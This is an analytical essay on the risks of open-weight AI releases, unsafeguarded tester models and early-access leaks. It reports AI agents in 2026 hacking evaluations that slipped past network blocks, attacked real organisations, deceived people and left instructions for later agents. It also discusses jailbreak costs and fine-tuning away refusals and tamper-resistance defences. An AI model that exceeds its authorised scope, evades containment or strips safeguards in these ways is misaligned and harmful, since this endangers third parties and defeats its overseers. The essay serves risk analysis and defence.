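Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Someone checking a downloaded model for planted faults therefore can't look at what it learned from. For reasons like this, Brammer puts downloading by application, free downloading and fully open access on three separate levels. For misuse, downloading by application differs from free downloading only until one approved recipient leaks the files, as happened with LLaMA.

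How much protection is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights depends on how good its filters were. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Publishing the weights of a model that refuses almost nothing removes little protection compared with publishing those of a model that withstands 1,700 hours of attacks.

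The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it. Even a published model with no flaws can become more dangerous, because other people can train it further. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Moonshot then trained the same model further, using much more computing power, and one resulting version solved 90.5 per cent. Few outsiders could afford that much training, but a rich one could have done it with the published weights, and the score of 33.3 per cent was no guide to the result.

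The conclusion follows only if the published model is more useful for harm than anything people could already download. The four premises leave out this condition, and most disagreement about open weights is about whether it holds.

### The same model, hosted and released

Suppose a company has a model that is good at finding flaws in industrial software, and a researcher reports that criminals are using it about 40 times a day to shut down a particular brand of heating controller in hospitals. The company's options depend on whether it has released the weights.

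| Task that day | Hosted model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the users | Search the logs for requests about the controller | Wait for victims to come forward |
| Stop them | Close their accounts, add a filter, or switch the model off | Remove the download page and ask hosting companies to drop the model |
| Correct the model | Retrain it and replace it for everyone | Publish a corrected version, which criminals can ignore |
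| Protect the hospitals | Warn them and the manufacturer, with a list of likely targets | Warn them and the manufacturer |

If the company takes two days to close the accounts and block the requests, the hosted model contributes to 80 more shutdowns. With the released model, the attacks continue until the manufacturer has written a fix and the hospitals have installed it. If that takes 60 days, there are 2,400 more shutdowns.

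The difference comes almost entirely from how slowly the hospitals can protect themselves. If they could install a fix in three days, releasing the weights would have caused only 40 extra shutdowns. For a biological weapon, the equivalent of a fix might be a vaccine, which takes months at best. The hosted model's advantage also depends on someone at the company reading the logs. If the company notices nothing for 60 days, hosting the model is no safer than releasing the weights.

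### How far open models trail closed ones

By keeping a model's weights private, a developer gains roughly the time between that model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

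The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so two measurements of the same model taken a month apart will differ by a month. The gap also covers only models the public can use, and a developer's private models may be further ahead.

By most measures, open-weight models lag closed ones by longer in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored about the same on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a narrower gap for earlier models, and says the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American testing centre CAISI,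 compares GLM-5.2 with particular closed models.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
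| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task completed | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |

The chairmen of the House committees wrote in November that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 builds exploits (working attacks on software flaws) at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Part of Epoch AI's apparent disagreement comes from its later measurement date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, but caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

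A head start of a few months can help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became public.

### Objections

If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, publishing a model's weights changes little for anyone who knows about the other model and can switch to it. OpenAI made this argument as part of its case for publishing gpt-oss, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The argument holds for most releases, because most new open models are no better than the best existing one. It doesn't hold for a closed model that is more capable than any open one. Publishing Claude Fable 5.2 today would give everyone an ability that they would otherwise wait at least three months for. Even with ordinary releases,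 small added risks can accumulate if every developer compares its model only with the previous release.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3, which is about as capable, had been public for over a month with little public evidence of new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of the month after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stands by this claim but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

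A month was too short to tell, because companies often discover break-ins long after they happen and public reports rarely name the model involved. An exception is a set of breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running at least partly on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models for serious attacks, but not what the same attacker would have achieved with a jailbroken hosted model.

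The best open models need hardware that few criminals own, but criminals can still use them because companies rent them out by the token. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

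A host can log its customers' activity and ban them, so renting restores some of the monitoring that release removed. Someone who wants to avoid that can rent bare computers and load the weights there. A small criminal group could afford this. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious web page, as Lambert points out. The hardware needed to run the largest models therefore keeps out casual misusers but few people with a budget.

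People also jailbreak closed models. When a universal jailbreak costs $58, as it did for Grok 4.5, publishing the weights would give people little more access to answers the model normally refuses to give. It would still let them use the model privately and keep it permanently. Anthropic was able to disclose that a criminal had automated break-ins with Claude Code because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. On the best-protected closed models, jailbreaks are expensive and stop working when the developer finds them.

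Openness also benefits research, since much of what researchers know about refusal, steering and emergent misalignment comes from models that they could download and examine. It helps defenders too. A hospital's security staff who can't get access to Mythos Preview can run GLM-5.3 on their own systems, and Fasano and colleagues concede that such models can help defenders. These benefits offset the risk only where defenders act on what they find. In Lee's experiment, the flaws had already been fixed, and the danger came from the delay before users received the fix.

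Given these objections, publishing an average model adds little risk, but the concern that a release can't be undone still largely applies to a model well ahead of what people can already download.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training hides a model's knowledge, and fine-tuning on a handful of examples exposes it again. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes far more data and skill. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier to select which ones to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

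The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, with no measurable loss on other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biological-threat text, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. By comparison, fine-tuning removed most of Llama 2's refusals within six steps.

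O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The attacker has to find the documents first, which helps the defender somewhat, but a capable model could still explain and combine them. The models they tested were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

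Moonshot tried a similar idea on a large commercial model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and compared the model with a version trained on that material.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, uncut | 90.5% |
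| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cut and by 47.7 with it, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cut could not remove what K3 had already learned, which may be part of the reason it didn't prevent more. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than pathogen biology is, because writing an exploit uses the same programming and debugging skills that customers pay for.

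The cut made a difference to marginal risk. Without it, the model would have beaten DeepSeek's by nearly five points and scored highest on this test among the open models Moonshot compared. As released, it scored below DeepSeek's, which people could already download. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how quickly a stranger could restore the missing 9.5 points by training the public weights on hacking tasks.

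### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers instead try to make a finished model hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed a well-known method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still fail at the harmful task after that fine-tuning but keep its ordinary abilities. In the paper's tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

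*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, later showed that small changes to the attacker's training set-up, even to the order of the examples, could defeat such defences, because the simulated attacker had been too predictable. The 2026 study that got past two fine-tuning defences without any fine-tuning showed that a model can resist one kind of tampering but not another. O'Brien and colleagues say that methods applied after training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

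Once the weights are released, attackers can study the defence for as long as they like, and the developer can't update the copies they hold. A tamper-resistant model that withstands every known attack for two years may fail in the third. Tamper resistance could still be worth having if it raises the cost of removing safeguards from $5 to $50,000, because that excludes most people. So far, no method applied after training has resisted attackers who adapt to it that well.

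### Testing the worst case first

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two copies that the company trained to be as harmful as possible and never released. OpenAI trained one by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and the other on hacking competitions in a coding environment.

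Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the company's risk tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires strong safeguards, in both areas. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological ability compared with other open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier.

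This is a better test than measuring the model as published, because it covers what the weights could become, though it is limited by its budget. OpenAI used its own training methods, which it calls field-leading, but anyone can try again in later years with newer methods and computers. K3's rise from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent shows how far extra training can move a score. The conclusion about other open models was also out of date within months, as stronger ones came out and made this release less worrying by comparison.

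OpenAI was judging its own product and had reasons to want to publish it. A developer in that position could let outside testers do the harmful training, or it could set the passing score in advance.

### When someone steals the weights

Developers of closed models fear theft most, and some of the objections above don't apply to it. A public release gives defenders the same model as attackers, but a thief who keeps the files secret gains a tool that nobody else can study, and the victims may not know that anyone has it. The thief may also get a model stronger than anything on sale.

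*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the software that runs the model. It also defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it would probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
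|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

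They recommend keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running programmes against insider threats. They think the fifth level would need years of development and help from national security agencies.

Large weight files take longer to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over six hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes 26 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

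The value of a stolen model depends on how long open models take to match it. If a state steals the best closed model on sale and an open equivalent appears three months later, the state gains a three-month head start, plus whatever it learned from studying the model. The case for protecting models from theft is therefore stronger for hacking ability, where open models lag further behind, than for a model that open developers have nearly matched.

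When a developer gives the weights to a partner, the partner's computers have to be protected too. Suppose each organisation that holds a copy has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy is lost that year is 2 per cent with one holder, about 10 per cent with five and about 64 per cent with 50. If a developer protects its own systems to the fourth security level but sends the weights to a university at the second, the weights are in practice protected only to the second level. Hosted white-box access avoids this added risk because the weights stay on the developer's systems.

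### What policymakers and companies want

The November 2026 report by the House committees makes the most detailed case for government action. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compare the trend to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

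The chairmen accept open weights in principle. Their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative to Chinese models, because companies choose those for their price, performance and the freedom to customise them. A bill that advanced in Congress in September had the same two aims, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the kind of model the chairmen want more of.

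Mozilla wants open models wherever they come from. It says they allow uses that no commercial supplier would serve, such as speech software for te reo Māori that a New Zealand broadcaster owns outright. It also points to price, since the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on one index at 60 per cent of the cost. Mozilla adds that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its leading models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, argues that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards have significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. Moonshot takes a middle position. It publishes its weights but says that it doesn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

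Replacing Chinese open models with American ones, as the chairmen prefer, would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because neither can be recalled. Banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't reduce misuse either, because criminals could still download them. Supporters of openness, meanwhile, rarely explain how they would respond if a model turned out to be far more dangerous than its tests suggested. The chairmen's proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences would help against copies already in circulation, whichever country they came from.

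## Model versions without safeguards for outside testers

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let selected outsiders use a version without the usual safeguards, by running it on the developer's own computers and giving those testers accounts. The testers can then use ordinary prompts to get outputs that other users would need a jailbreak or fine-tuning to get.

### What "without safeguards" can mean

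A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so it tries to help a tester who asks about a weapon. A normal model with its filters off may still refuse some requests because of its refusal training. Under trusted access, the developer lowers the safeguards in one field for users it has vetted, as OpenAI does for security professionals in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

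| Version | Refusal training | Filters | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Absent | Usually off | The developer's own staff, a few evaluators |
| Normal model, filters off | Present | Off, sometimes for one subject only | Evaluation firms and government institutes |
| Trusted access | Present, sometimes loosened | Relaxed or off in one field | Vetted companies and professionals |

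Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside testers models with the cyber filters turned off. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some early-access partners also get reduced safeguards for defensive security work, and partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) distinguishes these versions more carefully than news reports, which tend to lump them together. The models in Anthropic's tests ran without the company's filters and usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. OpenAI (2026) refers more loosely to "lowered safeguards" in outside tests of its models.

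### Why testers ask for them

When a model refuses test tasks, its score reflects its safeguards as well as its abilities. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 30 of those 60. The tester records a score of 30, and the developer may release the model with protections suited to that score. Anyone who later finds a jailbreak can use the model to solve the other 30 tasks too.

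OpenAI's stated reason for running a hacking evaluation without its production filters is to estimate the most the model can do. *Incident Report*, published by the British institute AISI on 4 August, gives the same reason and adds that AISI, as a trusted partner, can switch the filters off itself.

Jailbreaking the public version instead would take AISI's experts hours for each well-defended model. It would also make the measurements less accurate, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Testers who have both versions can run the same tasks with the filters on and off to measure the filters' effect.

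### What the missing safeguards add

A version without safeguards adds the most risk when the model's safeguards are strongest, because anyone with an account on it needs no skill or time to get past them. In FAR.AI's tests, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58, so a version of that model without safeguards would save a misuser little more than that. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

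Removing safeguards adds more risk for long tasks than for short ones. If an agent needs 200 harmful steps to break into a network and a filter catches 2 per cent of such steps, independently of each other, the agent gets through undetected only 1.8 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). A single dangerous question would get past the same filter 98 per cent of the time.

Few people could misuse an unprotected version: a dishonest employee of a testing firm, a vetted customer who turns from defence to attack, or someone using another person's login. A state would want such an account if the model were more capable than any it could download. An ordinary criminal could get access only if an account leaked.

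With hosted access, the developer can still log every prompt, cap usage, close the account and keep the filters on for other subjects. Someone testing a model's hacking abilities doesn't need its biology filters removed. But logs help only if someone reads them, and misuse is hard to spot because testers are paid to send harmful requests. Irregular is a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate actions in such a test. The incidents it was looking for occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of runs would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

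### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed harm that occurred even though no tester was dishonest. AI agents in hacking exercises had gone beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack and acted against real organisations. The agents had internet access every time, though it came about in different ways.

| Who ran the test | Whose models | Safeguards, by the tester's or developer's account | Internet access | Made public |
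|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Reduced | Blocked, but the models got around the block | 21 July |
| Irregular | Anthropic | Filters and misuse monitoring off, safety training kept | Open by mistake | 30 July, 9 September |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Reduced | Open by mistake | 4 August |
| Irregular | Meta | Not specified | Open by mistake | Early August |
| Irregular | Google | Not specified | Open by mistake | 18 September |
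| AISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cyber filters off | Open on purpose | 4 August |

After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

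OpenAI's model in Irregular's test broke into a real website, and Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta confirmed that one of its models exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May.

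AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, including attempts to deceive real people. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person stopped the model. Its staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped everything within an hour.

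The most damaging case happened inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training.

Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models, then restarted it under new rules. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office counted three months between the earliest known incident and its discovery, but the delay is about seven months if the January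 case is included.

### One faulty set-up, several incidents

Irregular ran the tests in four of the six rows above. It attributes the breaches at all four companies to one issue, in which models could reach the internet from an environment meant to be closed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "One incident, four announcements" and dates the events to May.

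That goes too far, because Anthropic alone describes four incidents, with four different models, the first in January. Irregular traces the issue to one exercise, in which the invented target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. Anthropic describes a different exercise for each of its first three incidents, and a coincidence of names explains only one of those. It is more accurate to say that one vendor's faulty set-up led to several incidents. The number of victims is harder to state. Models from more than one developer attacked the same web address, so adding up the companies' announcements could count one organisation several times.

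OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July concerned a test the company ran itself, although an earlier article, The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all escaped and that every disclosure named Irregular. AISI's tests did not involve Irregular either. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* distinguishes the OpenAI and AISI events from those involving Irregular. Robinson (2026) does too, and adds a separate case in which Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested by the firm Frontier Security, fetched the answers to a benchmark from a website that its sandbox allowed it to visit. This made the test result unreliable, but the model did not attack anyone.

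The distinction affects what needs fixing. Irregular needed to check that its environment was actually closed, while AISI had to reconsider a deliberate choice. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be isolated, but its models found a way out.

### Safeguards, network or the model's own conduct

Marginal risk is hard to work out for these incidents because several things had to go wrong together. Some invented figures show the difficulty by giving the expected number of incidents in 10,000 runs of the same test.

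| | Filters on | Filters off | Added by turning filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet blocked | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Internet open | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Switching the filters off adds 9 incidents when the connection is open and 0.1 when it is closed. Opening the connection adds 9.9 incidents when the filters are off. Each change accounts for nearly all the harm, so the two shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. There is therefore no single answer to what fraction of the harm came from missing safeguards, but we can still ask what would have happened if one thing had been different.

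The main Anthropic incidents would probably not have happened with filters on. The company tested this afterwards and found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. But those filters are designed to block hacking, so they would also have disrupted the legitimate exercise. In practice, running these tests with filters makes them much less informative.

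Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if internet access had been properly blocked. This is the easiest of the possible fixes, and it would have worked without defeating the purpose of the test. It isn't a complete fix, because OpenAI's models started in a closed environment and still reached the outside through the one internal service they could use to install software.

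AISI's test gives the best evidence about the models' conduct, because every model faced the same kind of exercise with an open connection.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The difference between 21 and 3 per cent is large, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some of the other models may also have been unable to do what Mythos 5 did.

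On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew the strong form of that claim. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident, editing the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, and the model kept attacking until the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

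Two models, Gemini and an unreleased Anthropic research model, stopped attacking when they identified the companies as real. But when Anthropic re-ran its model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The wording of the tests contributed too. Anthropic's prompts falsely told Claude that it had no internet access and didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents in that report what they were forbidden to do online. Tasks with no solution also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one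 another while looking for a way round.

On this evidence, the open connection was the easiest cause to avoid, and the model's conduct best explains why some runs went wrong and others didn't. The missing filters would have caught most of the rest. We can learn very little from the incidents about dishonest testers, who remain the main reason to restrict these versions.

### Who should run the test, and where

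A developer could keep the unprotected version to itself and run the tests on outsiders' behalf. This would remove the risks of a dishonest tester and a leaked account, but not the risk of a reckless model, as OpenAI's case showed. It would also bring the agents closer to things worth stealing. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, while Irregular's environment had no connection to Anthropic's internal systems or customer data, so the failure there could not spread to them. The developer would also be evaluating its own work. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not grasp what that meant.

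For tests of dangerous knowledge, as opposed to dangerous actions, a reasonable compromise is possible. Outsiders could write the questions about pathogens, and the developer could run them on a helpful-only model and return only the scores. The testers would then be unable to follow up on a partly correct answer, which is often how they find out what a model knows.

The other option is to give testers the unprotected version only in a sealed environment. Anthropic now asks this of outside organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default the environment may connect only to the model, and the tester has to verify this before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to break out, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. Prompts should give boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet")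 rather than as descriptions that may be false. A monitor has to watch the test and end it if the model leaves its bounds.

Irregular counters that some realistic tests need the internet because real attackers use it. AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools. It now intends to justify internet access case by case and build finer network controls. A list of approved downloads would meet much of the need, but OpenAI's models got out through that kind of service, so the list would need monitoring too.

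A sealed environment with live monitoring is the better choice for most hacking evaluations. It still allows independent testing and removes the cause common to all of Irregular's cases. Monitoring can still fail. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

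Trusted-access customers can't work in a sealed environment, because they need to use the model on real networks. AISI points out that the configurations it tested are not sold commercially, but partners who have Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards have something close to the version that took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing the rules for those partners. An obvious rule would be for each partner to register the systems it is entitled to test, so that a live monitor can stop the model when it touches anything else.

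## Early access to unreleased models and how it leaks

Before a company releases a model, it often lets selected outsiders use it for weeks or months. Most of them can only send prompts and read the replies. Early access can still add a lot of risk, because nobody else has an equally capable model yet and few people have prepared for one.

Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a web browser that no earlier tool could find, and the browser's makers, who also have the model, fix two a day. An attacker who gets access to the model on the first day finds all 100 flaws unfixed. An attacker who gets access after 40 days finds 20, and after 50 days finds none. The same depth of access therefore adds less risk each day as the makers fix the flaws.

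Early access also exposes commercial secrets. A competitor who gets access to an unreleased model learns what the company will sell next and how good it is, and can start distilling it before it goes on sale.

### Three leaks

| | LLaMA, 2023 | Sora, 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held access | Researchers whom Meta approved one by one | Hundreds of artists | About 50 organisations, plus people working for Anthropic's contractors |
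| Depth | The weights | Prompts and outputs, through an API | Prompts and outputs, through an API |
| How it got out | Someone posted a download link | Testers let the public use their login | A contractor's worker and others guessed where the model was |
| How long outsiders had it | Permanently | About three hours | At least two weeks |
| What outsiders reportedly did | Generated text, such as Tinder conversations | Made video clips | Built simple websites |

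Meta vetted the researchers who applied for LLaMA, but then gave each of them the complete files. Within days, a link to them appeared on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", because anyone with bad intentions could use it while people who respected Meta's rules still couldn't.

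In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta asking how many researchers it had approved for access to LLaMA and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They warned of spam, fraud and malware, but the uses of LLaMA they cited were mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The letter is evidence that Meta lost control of the model, but only weak evidence that the leak did much harm.

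On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, leaked access to it in protest by publishing a page on Hugging Face where anyone could use the model. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that they accused OpenAI of using them for "art washing" and objected that the company controlled which outputs they could share. According to Digital Trends, the page ran on the testers' own authentication tokens, the codes an API uses to check that a request comes from an approved user.

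The page gave out confidential details about Sora as well as video clips. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that a developer, Tibor Blaho, read the page's code and found signs of preset styles and several versions of Sora, including a "turbo" variant. OpenAI had required its testers not to share confidential details. It released Sora to the public in December, so the leak gave outsiders a head start of only about two weeks.

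Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and defenders needed it before attackers had anything similar.

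A handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos the same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. Its source said that one member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models to evaluate them. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format of earlier ones, which had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a training-data company that works with several leading developers. If that account is right, that member's login already worked for Mythos, and the group needed only the address.

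Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Bloomberg reports that the forum users sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity, but also that they chose tasks such as building simple websites to try to avoid detection, which makes the lack of cybersecurity prompts less reassuring. They proved their access with screenshots and a live demonstration, but the claim that they did nothing worse rests on one unnamed person, though Anthropic could check it against its logs. The same person said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

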